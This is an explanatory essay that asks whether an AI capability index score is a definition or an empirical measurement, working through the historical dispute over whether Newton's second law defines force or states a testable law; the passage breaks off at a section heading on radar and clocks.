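# Can an AI capability score be a definition rather than a measurement? What the dispute over Newton's second law shows

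## Background: capability scores, definitions and laws

An AI capability score is a single number that a statistical model assigns to an AI system based on the system's results in many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to reflect a broad ability that helps with many tasks rather than any specific skill.

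On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new language model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among the model's achievements a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. Two days after the release, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, that the model had scored a record 174 on the ECI. Epoch says that these scores are meaningful only for comparing models. For scale, Stewart (2026), in the newsletter's September issue, put the rise in the top score at 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

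Suppose someone doubts the score of 174 and asks what result could show it to be wrong. A person's height can be checked with a tape measure, but it is hard to say how to check this score.

The doubter might test the score against ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them top the ECI. This is a problem for anyone who took a record score to mean that a model would be a competent colleague. But a model can outperform every other model and still do worse than an employee, so Epoch can accept Hong's finding and keep the score of 174.

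Differences between fields don't refute the overall score either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the score of an OpenAI model that led the index before Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167, so a doubter could ask which model is more capable. Epoch explains such gaps by saying that a model performs in mathematics like a model with a higher general score, and less well elsewhere. Epoch also grants that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own domain.

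A third attempt would be a new test on which Fable 5.2 does surprisingly badly. Epoch fits the index jointly to all its data, so adding the bad result would change the scores a little. Scores can shift slightly even for a model whose own data have not changed. Fable 5.2 might drop to 172, or the new test might be rated harder than anyone had thought. Either way, Epoch would revise its table, and it is not obvious that the result would refute anything.

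These replies may be fair, or they may be of a kind that would protect the number from any result. To tell which, we need to know what sort of statement "Fable 5.2 has a capability of 174" is, and for that we need some terms.

### From scores to capability

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test AI systems. A *score* is the observed result, usually the share of tasks that the system solved. MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, asks systems to name the handwritten digits in small greyscale images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what one may infer from benchmarks, reports that current methods score about 99.87% on MNIST. Good systems now get nearly every digit right, so MNIST is no longer useful for telling them apart.

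The practical reason for having an index is that benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and two models released far apart in time may never have been tested on the same one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how to combine nearly 40 benchmarks of differing difficulty into a single scale on which even such models can be compared.

The scale is supposed to show *capability*, the property of an AI system that evaluators take a score to reveal. Whether this property exists apart from the scores is part of the dispute, so using the word here does not assume that it does. A *capability score* is the number that the statistical model assigns to a system as its capability. The 99.87% on MNIST is a score that anyone can get by counting right answers, while the 174 is a capability score, which cannot be calculated without a statistical model.

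Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general point in a short formula, M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply an inference I. Without the assumptions a score is only a fact about one particular set of tasks. The most modest inference runs from a system's score on the benchmark to its expected score on fresh tasks of the same kind. Write L₁ for the error on the first task (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right), L₂ for the error on the second, and so on up to n tasks. The observed error rate is then

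(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n,

and the expected error rate is the value that this average approaches as n grows. Three conditions are enough to justify the step from one to the other. The test tasks must be independent of the system, so that, for instance, its developers did not train it on them. The tasks must be independent draws from one and the same population of tasks. And there must be enough of them.

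That inference goes only slightly beyond the data. Its conclusion is still an error rate on handwritten digits, and a doubter could check it by collecting more digits. Inferring a capability goes further, because collecting more digits produces only more scores and never lets us observe the capability directly.

Such a quantity, inferred from observations rather than observed directly, is called a *latent quantity*. Psychologists have worked with latent quantities for over a century, inferring intelligence or extraversion from answers to test questions. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, also treats AI capability as latent, because evaluators cannot read it off an instrument and have to infer it from indirect signs such as benchmark results.

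Reading a quantity off an instrument is less direct than it looks. A household thermometer shows the length of a column of coloured liquid. To get a temperature from it, one has to assume that the liquid expands as it warms, and that equal rises in temperature add equal lengths to the column. The maker relies on this assumption when marking the column's height at two fixed points, say in melting ice and in boiling water, and dividing the distance between the marks into equal steps. Perrier contrasts AI's many ill-defined attributes with physical quantities such as length and temperature, which have well-established principles of measurement. The contrast is real, but temperature isn't directly visible either. The difference may instead be that there are many sorts of thermometer, and their readings need not agree. Two thermometers that contain different liquids, marked at the same fixed points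 with equal steps between, give different readings in the middle of the range. At least one of the liquids must therefore be expanding unevenly, so the assumption behind the equal steps can be wrong.

### Definitions, laws and units

A *definition* fixes what a term means, so no observation can refute it. For example, average speed is defined as distance divided by time. A driver who covers 120 kilometres in two hours has averaged 60 kilometres an hour, and it would make no sense to test the formula on more drivers. If the odometer was faulty, the 60 was wrong and should be recalculated with the same formula from a more accurate distance.

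An *empirical law* relates quantities in a way that observation could show to be false. For example, the distance a body falls from rest, without air resistance, grows with the square of the time, so it falls about 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two. Like the formula for speed, this is an equation linking distance and time, but here the two can be measured separately, and the distance after two seconds could have been 15 metres.

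A *choice of unit* determines how large a number represents a given amount. The driver's 60 kilometres an hour is about 37 miles an hour, and switching the logbook to miles changes every figure in it without changing the journey. The ECI involves a choice like this. Epoch scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, would have 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 would have 150, so GPT-5's 150 is not something anyone could have discovered.

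Readers often cannot tell from a statement's wording whether it is a definition or an empirical claim, and the same words can change from one to the other over time. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at normal pressure" was once true by definition, because the scale set 100 degrees at water's boiling point. Physicists have since defined the degree using a constant of nature. The sentence is now an empirical claim, and strictly speaking a false one, because the boiling point is about 99.97 degrees.

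The difference between a law and a definition matters mostly because a law can be used to make predictions. Someone who has timed the first second of a fall can use the law to predict where the body will be after two seconds, and can be wrong. Someone who works out the average speed of a finished journey only restates the distance and time already recorded. Similarly, if the equation behind the capability index is a law, a model's results on ten benchmarks can be used to predict its result on an eleventh, and that prediction could be wrong. If the equation is a definition, a score of 174 is a usefully compact summary of results Epoch already had, but it is not evidence about how the model will do on the next test.

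A quantity introduced by definition can still appear in statements that are not definitions. Average speed is a matter of definition, but the claim that traffic on a particular road has become slower since 2020 could be false. The ECI also appears in claims of this sort. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points seemed to correspond roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. At a rise of 14 points a year, the time horizon of the best models should double about every four months. METR's figures could contradict this. So even if the capability equation turned out to be a definition, claims that use the resulting scores could still be empirical.

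### Newton's second law and the question about capability

The best-known equation to have raised this difficulty is Isaac Newton's second law of motion, published in 1687. Textbooks now write it as F = ma, meaning that the net force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. Acceleration, *a*, is the rate at which velocity changes. A car that gains 2 metres per second of speed every second has an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Mass, *m*, in kilograms, expresses how much a body resists such a change. Force, *F*, in newtons, expresses the everyday notion of a push or a pull as a quantity, and the net force is the sum of all the pushes and pulls on the body, taking account of their directions. A 1,000-kilogram car needs a net force of 2,000 newtons to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the car is loaded until its mass is 2,000 kilograms, the same net force produces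 half the acceleration.

Physicists have long disagreed about whether Newton's second law defines force or is a law about forces that one can identify in some other way.

The equation behind a capability score has a similar form. It relates a model's benchmark score to the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty through an S-shaped curve. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes it, a model far below a benchmark's difficulty does no better than guessing, a model far above it gets close to 100%, and in between the score rises with capability. Only the benchmark score can be observed, much as one can film a car and work out its acceleration but cannot film the force. In Epoch's account, a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. This mutual dependence does not settle whether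 the account is circular, because the unknowns in simultaneous equations also depend on each other, and many such equations have a definite solution.

The comparison with mechanics has a precedent in the theory of testing. Georg Rasch, the Danish statistician whose model of test results underlies many capability scores, discussed his models alongside Newton's second law.

The question is whether the equation that links benchmark scores to capability and difficulty is an empirical law, which some set of results could show to be false, or a definition of capability, which no results could. New data may well move Fable 5.2's score from 174 to 172, but that would leave the equation unchanged, just as a better odometer corrects an average speed without changing the formula for speed. Researchers who work on these scores describe capability differently. Epoch writes of an "underlying" capability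 that the index is meant to capture, which suggests something that exists before anyone measures it. Perrier holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose, which sounds much more like a definition.

Two other disputes about AI scores sound similar but should be kept separate from this one. The first is about badly made benchmarks, which may have ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. This is a serious problem, and in October 2026 *The Epoch Brief* announced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative in which Epoch audits the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026). But an answer key can be corrected without changing the equation, and even if every benchmark were flawless, one would still have to ask whether the equation could fail.

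The other dispute is about whether AI systems "really" think or understand. A chess rating helps forecast who will win a game, whether the player is a grandmaster or a program, and whatever one believes about the program's inner life. Similarly, someone could be convinced that Fable 5.2 thinks and regard the 174 as mere bookkeeping, or deny that it thinks and still hold that the 174 measures something.

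## Is F = ma a definition of force or a law about it?

Physicists have disagreed on this question for about 150 years. In *Newton's second law*, Stefanini and Reali sort them into two schools. Most advanced treatises on mechanics follow Gustav Kirchhoff, the German physicist whose 1876 lectures made the second law a definition of force. The other school treats it as a law of nature. Its best-known member is Richard Feynman, who devoted a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics* to the question in the early 1960s. Physicists also debated the question in journals for physics teachers, where Leonard Eisenbud wrote about the classical laws of motion in 1958.

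### How the circle arises

To test F = ma on a trolley, an experimenter would measure the force, the mass and the acceleration separately, then check whether the force equals the product of the other two. Acceleration is easy to measure with a film, a ruler and a clock. If the trolley has a mass of 2 kilograms and the film shows an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the force should be 6 newtons. Checking this requires a value for the force that doesn't come from the equation itself, which is hard to find.

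In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered possible definitions of force. He rejected the traditional one, that force is the cause of motion, because it doesn't tell anyone how to measure a force. He asked instead when two forces are equal. Defining equal forces as those that give the same body the same acceleration doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can detach a force from one body and apply it to another. We can't, for example, take the Sun's pull on the Earth and apply it to Mars.

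Poincaré had two objections to comparing forces with a standard weight, though this method looks more promising. If the same lump of iron exactly balances an upward force on one body and later on another, both forces seem to equal the iron's weight. But the iron weighs slightly more at the pole than at the equator, and he thought a definition should be exact. His more serious objection was that the method assumes Newton's third law, that two bodies always act on each other with equal and opposite forces. The iron's weight acts on the iron, while the iron's pull acts on the other body, and the experimenter needs the third law to set that pull equal to the weight.

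Testing the third law first would require a way of measuring forces, which is what was missing to begin with. Kokarev (2009), in *Three lectures on Newton's laws*, runs into the same problem with a dynamometer, which shows force by the stretch of a spring. The remaining option is to calculate the force by multiplying the trolley's mass by its acceleration. That gives 2 × 3 = 6 newtons, as the second law requires. But if the film had shown 5 metres per second squared, the force would have come out at 10 newtons, and the result would still have agreed with the law.

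Kirchhoff accepted this and defined force as the product of mass and acceleration. He thought mechanics should describe motions as completely and simply as possible, and he was content to leave out their causes. But his definition depends on a sound account of mass. Someone who then defines mass as force divided by acceleration is reasoning in a circle and can't determine the value of either.

### Mach's way out

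Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, had already found a way to define mass without circular reference to force. In 1867 he proposed to define it solely by the accelerations that bodies give each other, as Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* recounts. The journal he sent the paper to rejected it.

Hartmann (2015), in *Physical Determination of the Action*, sets out the reasoning for two colliding bodies A and B, and traces the idea back to Leonhard Euler in the eighteenth century. Write Δv for a body's change of velocity and Δt for the duration of the collision. Then

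m_A Δv_A = F_A Δt = −F_B Δt = −m_B Δv_B.

The equalities at the two ends come from the second law and the one in the middle from the third. Leave out the middle, and the forces disappear:

m_A / m_B = −Δv_B / Δv_A.

Two gliders, A and B, sit at rest on a nearly frictionless track with a compressed spring between them. When the spring is released, A moves left at 1 metre per second and B moves right at 3. By Mach's rule, A has three times the mass of B, and the experimenter needs only a ruler and a clock to find this. If we choose one object to serve as the kilogram, we can find every other mass by comparison, and then define force as mass times acceleration without circularity.

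This removes the circle, but it also makes both laws untestable, because the second law now defines force and the third is part of the definition of mass. Poincaré saw that we can still test by experiment whether the mass ratio stays constant. The gliders' mass ratio might have been 3 to 1 with a weak spring and 4 to 1 with a strong one.

Suppose we add a third glider, C, and trials show that A has three times the mass of B, and B has twice the mass of C. Then A must have six times the mass of C, but a trial of A against C might give five. In that case no three masses would fit the results, and Mach's definition could not assign masses to the gliders. With ten gliders there are 45 pairs to try but only nine independent mass ratios, because comparing each of the other nine gliders with the first determines the rest. The other 36 results could all disagree with those ratios. So even the version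 of mechanics with the most definitions makes claims that experiments could contradict.

Poincaré was less satisfied with the definition than this suggests, because no two bodies are ever alone. The Earth, the track and, very slightly, the Moon also act on glider A. To find how much of its acceleration is due to B, we have to assume that any two bodies act on each other along the line between them, with a strength that depends only on their distance, and that a third body doesn't interfere. He doubted that anyone could guarantee this. Without these assumptions, we could still choose the masses so that the centre of gravity of an isolated system moves in a straight line at constant speed, but the only perfectly isolated system is the whole universe. He concluded, in what he called a confession of failure, that "masses are co-efficients which it is found convenient to introduce into calculations."

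Poincaré opens the same chapter by saying that the English are right to teach mechanics as an experimental science, even though this argument seems to leave it no factual content. He reconciled the two by looking at nearly isolated systems. It is a fact that their centres of gravity move very nearly in straight lines at steady speed. Physicists turn this approximate fact into an exact principle by agreeing to treat it as a convention. Poincaré denied that such principles are arbitrary: "Conventions, yes; arbitrary, no." The experiments that led people to adopt them were crude but good enough to justify the choice.

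### Feynman's complaint

Feynman thought that a definition of force, however precise, was useless by itself, because nobody can predict anything from it. To show this, he invented the "gorce", defined as the rate at which a body's position changes. This gives a new law of motion, that everything stands still unless a gorce acts on it. The law has no exceptions, because anything that moves has a gorce acting on it by definition, but nobody can use it to predict what will move.

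If F = ma were only a definition, force would be no better than gorce, a quantity Feynman made up and defined as the rate of change of position. But he argued that forces have properties besides being equal to mass times acceleration. For example, they come from material things, so where there is a force, we expect to find a body nearby that is responsible for it. He called F = ma an incomplete law. It amounts to advice to study mass times acceleration because the results will turn out to be simple.

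Poincaré's chapter contains a second answer, although he was writing about inertia. Just after two balls are thrown from the same window at different speeds, they are in the same place with the same surroundings but have different velocities, so the surroundings can't determine a body's velocity. Air resistance aside, their accelerations are the same. Poincaré generalised this to the principle that a body's acceleration depends only on the positions and velocities of itself and the bodies around it.

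He also described a solar system where people would have got this wrong because, by chance, all the planets move in perfect circles in one plane. Its astronomers would find that a planet's position is enough to determine its velocity, and they would base their mechanics on something like the gorce. If a massive star then passed through and scattered the orbits, they would expect the circles to return once it had gone. They would find ellipses instead, and have to start again. We therefore prefer force to gorce because of something we discovered, which we couldn't have learned from a definition of either word.

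To get an actual prediction from F = ma, one has to add a *force law*, a rule that gives the force in terms of something else. Take Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the Earth's pull on a body of mass m at distance r from its centre equal to GMm/r², where M is the Earth's mass and G is a constant. Setting this equal to ma gives

a = GM/r².

At the Earth's surface, falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. A body circling at distance r with acceleration a completes an orbit in time T = 2π√(r/a). For the Moon, r is 384,000 kilometres, which gives about 27.3 days, the time the Moon takes to orbit the Earth relative to the stars. If gravity weakened with the cube of the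 distance instead, the same calculation would give about seven months.

A follower of Kirchhoff could fairly reply that the Moon's mass cancelled, so we could have left out force and said only that acceleration towards the Earth is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. But mass cancels this way only with gravity. If a spring pulls in proportion to its stretch, the time a block takes to bob up and down on it is proportional to the square root of the block's mass. Four identical blocks tied together should therefore take twice as long as one, a prediction that depends on both the mass and the force law. If they took four times as long, something in the calculation would be wrong.

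The Kirchhoff side can still ask what would be wrong if the Moon departed from its predicted orbit. A physicist would most likely keep F = ma and either change the law of gravitation or look for an unseen body. Feynman probably would not have objected, since he had said himself that F = ma was an incomplete law. By this point the two schools agree on what can be predicted and disagree mainly about which parts of the theory deserve credit for the predictions.

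Feynman had another argument, which I'm inclined to call a draw if a report may have inclinations.

If F = ma were a definition, Feynman said, it would always be exactly true, and it isn't. An electron in a steady electric field gains speed more and more slowly as it approaches the speed of light, so its mass times its acceleration shrinks although the field hasn't changed. Physicists responded by taking force to be the rate of change of momentum. Feynman's school can describe F = ma as a law that failed at high speeds, while Kirchhoff's school can describe it as a definition that people dropped because it had become awkward. Both descriptions fit the history, and the two sides can agree on how the electron behaves.

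### A thread and a culture

Some physicists tried to supply the missing independent measurement. Poincaré discusses a group he calls the Thread School, after the work of Jules Andrade, which measured a force by how much it lengthens a thread. Suppose an experimenter ties a thread to body A and pulls until the thread is 1 millimetre longer. A accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and body B, pulled by the same thread with the same stretch, accelerates at 1. The experimenter then pulls harder, until the stretch is 2 millimetres, and A accelerates at 5. If F = ma holds, B should accelerate at 2.5 at that stretch. The experimenter doesn't need to know how stretch relates to force, only that the same stretch always means the same force.

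Poincaré objected that the school had used the third law to get from the force on the thread to the force on the body, and that no thread joins the Earth to the Sun. He asked why, if the definition fails for most forces, we shouldn't use Kirchhoff's definition everywhere and treat the thread experiment as a test of the third law or of how elastic bodies behave. This is hard to answer as a point about definitions. But if B had accelerated at 4, the result would have been surprising and needed an explanation, however we classified the experiment.

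A century later, Frank Wilczek (2004) returned to the problem from the standpoint of modern physics in *Whence the Force of F = ma?* He recalled that classical mechanics gave him the most trouble as a student. Coming from mathematics, he had expected a procedure for working out how things move, and F = ma isn't one. Acceleration comes from space and time, and mass reflects measurable properties of bodies, but force, he wrote, "has no independent meaning". Yet engineers successfully use the equation to design bridges and send spacecraft to Saturn.

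Wilczek explains that students absorb a "culture of force" along with the equation. They learn to assume that mass is conserved, that action equals reaction, that forces usually don't depend on velocity and that they act along the line between two bodies. Textbooks introduce many of these assumptions in worked examples, without comment. In the last part of the series, Wilczek (2005) compares F = ma to a language in which people can easily express facts about the world. The content comes from what they express in it, such as the law of gravitation and the rule that forces have sources nearby.

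This view is close to Kirchhoff's on the equation and Feynman's on mechanics. A language can't be false, but it can be poorly suited to its purpose. For example, nobody has written a short and accurate astronomy in terms of gorces.

### One equation with several uses

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that the question has no single answer, because physicists use the second law in several ways. The same sentence can be a definition in one use and an empirical statement in another. For example, an engineer who tracks a rocket and multiplies its mass by its acceleration to get the net force is using F = ma as a rule for finding forces, and nothing in that calculation could count against the rule. The engineer can also use the law to predict how fast a heavier rocket will climb, given its weight and the motor's known thrust, and this prediction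 could be wrong.

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), linked the law's status to how one organises the theory. Mathematicians can often choose which statements to take as axioms and which to prove from them, and there is a similar freedom here. For example, Poincaré's thread experiment tests F = ma if we define force by the stretch of the thread, but it tests a claim about threads if we define force as mass times acceleration. Defining force in both ways at once is risky, because the two definitions might disagree.

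Hilary Putnam argued in his 1962 essay *The Analytic and the Synthetic* that many scientific terms have no single defining condition, unlike "bachelor", which just means an unmarried man. These terms appear in a cluster of laws, and no one law in the cluster is the definition. His example was kinetic energy. Physicists before Einstein might well have said that kinetic energy was ½mv² by definition. When Einstein replaced the formula, physicists took him to have corrected their account of kinetic energy, not to have given the term a new meaning.

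The same happened with force. The third law, at least in its simple form, fails for the magnetic forces between moving charges, but physicists went on calling them forces because so many other laws still applied. Putnam's account explains this better than a strict definition would, but it doesn't say how many laws can be abandoned before the subject has changed. It is also little help with a term that appears in only one law. If capability appeared only in the equation that produces the scores, no other laws would keep its meaning fixed when someone revised that equation.

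### Ramsey and Carnap's division

If meaning and fact are spread over a whole theory, it would help to have a way to separate them without picking one equation as the definition. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, supplied the first half of such a method in 1929, and Rudolf Carnap later completed it.

Suppose a detective suspects that one person committed five burglaries, and names that person the Fox. The suspicion that one person committed all five could be false. The decision to call that person the Fox, if there is one, can't be false because it only introduces a name.

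Now write a theory as T(O, F, m), where O stands for everything observable, such as positions and times, and F and m are the terms in question. Ramsey's step is to remove the names and keep the claim that something fits:

R: there are quantities x and y such that T(O, x, y).

Carnap added a second statement to put the names back:

C: if there are such quantities, then F and m are such quantities.

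R and C together are equivalent to the original theory. Every observable consequence of the theory follows from R alone. C has no observable consequences of its own, so it works as a definition.

For F = ma alone, R is the claim that there are quantities x and y such that, for every body at every moment, x equals y times the acceleration. This is true however bodies move, because we can set y to 1 for every body and let x be its acceleration. So the second law on its own has no empirical part, as Kirchhoff's school maintained.

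We can next add that each body keeps the same mass in every encounter, and that the forces in an encounter are equal and opposite. R now requires a fixed positive number for each glider that agrees with all the trials. If the three trials give ratios of 3, 2 and 6, masses of 6, 2 and 1 fit. If they give 3, 2 and 5, no masses fit, and R is false. If we also add the law of gravitation, R requires the Moon to orbit the Earth in 27.3 days. The empirical part grows with each addition, although the equation F = ma stays the same.

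The method shows that Kirchhoff was right to call F = ma a definition when it is taken alone, and that Feynman was right that mechanics would be worthless if it contained nothing else. It also shows that the long search for a single defining equation failed because, in Carnap's version, the whole theory fixes what "force" and "mass" mean.

The main objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it in 1928 against a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell. If any way of assigning numbers to things counts as a quantity, then some assignment will satisfy the theory whenever the observable facts are as it requires and there are enough things. R therefore adds almost nothing to the claim that the theory's observable predictions are true, and someone who believes that the Sun really pulls on the Earth means more than that.

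One can reply that x and y must be genuine physical properties, not just any list of numbers. But then someone has to say which properties are genuine, and observations can't determine that. Newman's objection doesn't affect whether a result could count against a theory, because R keeps all the observable consequences. The objection is serious, though, for the question of whether force exists apart from the motions, or capability apart from the scores, which a good fit can't answer by itself.

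### What can fail and what physicists choose

Several parts of the culture of force have turned out to be false. Conservation of mass is the most instructive example because it looks like a truism. In the second part of his series, Wilczek (2004) gives the example of nuclear fusion. When two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, combine into helium and a neutron, the products have about 0.4% less mass than the ingredients, a difference equivalent to 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. In chemical reactions the change is only a few parts in a billion, so Antoine Lavoisier's careful weighing in the eighteenth century seemed to confirm that mass is conserved.

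One of the assumptions Poincaré needed to define mass was that forces act along the line between two bodies. He was right to distrust it, because it fails for molecules. Wilczek would replace both this rule and the third law with the conservation of momentum and angular momentum, which are more accurate. In *Comments on the Culture of the Force*, a reply to readers' letters, Wilczek (2005) added that a mechanics built on momentum and energy could avoid the problems of starting from F = ma.

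Other parts of mechanics are open to choice. Newton wrote only that the change of motion is *proportional* to the force. Stefanini and Reali point out that the modern version has an equals sign because physicists chose the newton to make the constant of proportionality 1. With force in pounds-force, mass in pounds and acceleration in feet per second squared, the constant is about 1/32, and engineers can design bridges just as well with those units.

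A more surprising choice is whether to count gravity as a force. Newton assumed that a body with no force on it moves in a straight line. Kokarev imagines a mechanics in which such a body moves in a parabola, the curve that a thrown ball follows. Near the ground, this version needs no force of gravity. An apple falls because no force acts on it, and the theory has to explain why an apple on a branch doesn't fall. Both versions predict the same landing place for every ball.

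Yet we can take gravity off the list of forces only because it accelerates all bodies alike, whatever they are made of. If lead fell faster than wood, bodies left to themselves would not all follow the same curve, and the parabola version would fail. Experimenters have checked that different materials fall alike to about one part in 10¹⁵.

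## The accelerometer and the spring balance: instruments that assume the law

Because different materials fall at the same rate, a spring can be used for more than weighing. In a paper first posted in 2015 and revised in or after 2022, Stefanini and Reali use one to identify a factual claim in F = ma.

Their instrument is the spring balance, or dynamometer, a spring with a hook at each end and a scale beside it. One hook hangs from a support, the other carries a body, and the user reads how far the spring has stretched. An accelerometer has much the same parts inside a casing. In the version that *Teaching special relativity in elementary physics or upper high school courses* (2025) describes, a spring connects a mass m to a rigid base. When the base accelerates to the right, the mass lags behind until the spring pulls hard enough to carry it along. If the pull is k times the stretch x, then

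kx = ma, and so a = kx/m.

If the mass is 0.1 kilograms and the spring's pull grows by 50 newtons per metre of stretch, a stretch of 4 millimetres indicates an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If someone stands the accelerometer on end, gravity stretches the spring even though nothing is accelerating, and the device becomes a gravimeter, an instrument that measures the strength of gravity.

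Formula One engineers read the output of a car's accelerometer as the car's acceleration, but the device responds only to the deformation of an elastic part. To convert deformation into acceleration, its maker assumes that the two are proportional. Stefanini and Reali point out that this assumption is the second law. They think it would be more accurate to say that accelerometers measure forces and dynamometers measure accelerations.

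An engineer who tested F = ma with an accelerometer alone would therefore always confirm it. If the spring pulls with 0.2 newtons, the accelerometer divides this by 0.1 kilograms and shows 2 metres per second squared. The engineer then multiplies by the mass and gets 0.2 newtons again. Even if the law were false and the car were really accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the display would still show 2 and the engineer's calculation would still agree with the law.

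### A second route to acceleration

The engineer needs a way to find the acceleration without the spring, and radar provides one. A station sends out a radio wave of frequency ν₀ and compares it with the echo from the car. At speeds far below the speed of light, c, a car approaching at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by

Δν ≈ 2ν₀v/c.

For a radar at 10 gigahertz and a car at 30 metres per second, the shift is 2,000 hertz. If it grows by 133 hertz every second, the car is accelerating towards the station at 2 metres per second squared. No spring, mass or force appears in this calculation, so the result could differ from the accelerometer's reading.

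Calibration laboratories make a comparison of this kind with lasers. ISO's *Methods for the calibration of vibration and shock transducers* (1999), which is still in force, sets out the procedure. A machine shakes the accelerometer smoothly back and forth while an interferometer tracks the movement, using the wavelength of light as its unit of length. At 160 shakes a second, a swing of 10 micrometres to either side gives a peak acceleration of (2π × 160)² × 0.00001, or about 10 metres per second squared. In a comparison published by BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, each laboratory divided the accelerometer's electrical output by the acceleration measured with the laser. Engineers normally use this ratio to correct the instrument. But if the output stopped being proportional to the acceleration, and deviated in the same way for every design of spring, they would have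 to start doubting the law.

Some physicists treat the second law as a claim that can be tested, rather than a definition, and look for places where it might fail. Since the 1980s a minority of astronomers have suggested that the law changes at accelerations below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, which would explain why the outer parts of galaxies rotate so fast. An earlier proposal for checking this on Earth relied on the moments when the laboratory's various motions through the galaxy nearly cancel, which happens only twice a year, briefly, and at two spots on the Earth's surface. *Testing the Newton second law in the regime of small accelerations* (De Lorenci, Faúndez-Abans and Pereira, 2010) proposes a set-up that would work anywhere and at any time.

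### What a balance reads inside a laboratory

Unlike the spring, radar gives only the car's acceleration relative to the station, so the echo would be the same if the car were coasting and the station were accelerating. Stefanini and Reali combine the two instruments to get round this limitation. They imagine physicists in closed laboratories, such as a ship's cabin, a lift or a spacecraft, each with a spring balance, and they state three empirical laws, labelled E1 to E3.

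E1 concerns the balance alone. When a body hangs at rest in a laboratory, the reading is

w = mγ,

where m depends only on the body and γ only on the laboratory. They call γ the gravity of the laboratory. This law can fail. If one body weighs three times as much as another on the ground, it must also weigh three times as much in an accelerating lift.

Stefanini and Reali call a laboratory inertial if every balance in it reads zero, as in an orbiting satellite or a lift whose cable has snapped. According to E2, any two inertial laboratories move at constant velocity relative to each other. Observers in all of them will therefore agree on another laboratory's acceleration, A, when they measure it by radar. By this standard, a laboratory on the ground is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, since that is the acceleration an observer in a falling lift would measure.

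E3 connects the two instruments:

γ = −KA,

where K is the same constant for every laboratory. The minus sign means that bodies in a laboratory accelerating upwards pull downwards on their balances. On this account E3 is the empirical content of Newton's second law, because physicists find γ with a spring inside the laboratory and A with radar from outside it. To recover the familiar form, take the spring's force on the body to be opposite to the weight, F = −w. The body shares the laboratory's acceleration, so F = Kma.

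Kokarev's objection that a dynamometer relies on the third law applies to that last step, which infers the pull on the body from the pull on the spring, but not to E3, which only compares a reading per kilogram with an acceleration.

Textbooks leave out K because measuring force in newtons makes it 1. Suppose physicists measured weight in "hookes", a unit that Stefanini and Reali define by the stretch of a standard spring, and a 1-kilogram body weighed 4.9 hookes on the ground. With A at 9.8, K would be 0.5. In a lift accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second squared, A is 11.8, so the same body should weigh 5.9 hookes. If the physicists switch to newtons, which are half as large, the readings become 9.8 and 11.8 and K becomes 1. But if the balance in the lift had read 6.5 hookes, K would have been 0.5 on the ground and 0.55 in the lift, and no unit could have made it 1 in both. Choosing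 a unit sets K in one laboratory, but physicists had to discover that the same value works in the others.

In Newton's own terms gravity is a force, and A becomes a − g, the body's ordinary acceleration minus the acceleration that gravity alone would give it. Engineers who build navigation systems call this difference the *specific force*. A 1-kilogram body gives these readings, with upward accelerations counted as positive:

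| Where the body hangs | a (m/s²) | g (m/s²) | Reading (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest on the ground | 0 | −9.8 | 9.8 |
| In a lift accelerating upwards at 2 m/s² | 2 | −9.8 | 11.8 |
| In free fall | −9.8 | −9.8 | 0 |
| In a rocket far from any mass, accelerating at 9.8 m/s² | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |

If a spring balance holding a 1-kilogram mass reads 9.8 newtons in a closed cabin, a physicist inside can't tell from the reading whether the cabin is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. A reading of 11.8 newtons could come from a lift accelerating upward on Earth or from a motionless room on a planet with stronger gravity. The spring responds only to the difference between the cabin's acceleration, a, and the acceleration due to gravity, g, and a better spring would only measure that difference more precisely. A submarine's navigation system therefore needs a stored model of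 the Earth's gravity to work out how the submarine is moving.

### What radar and clocks assume

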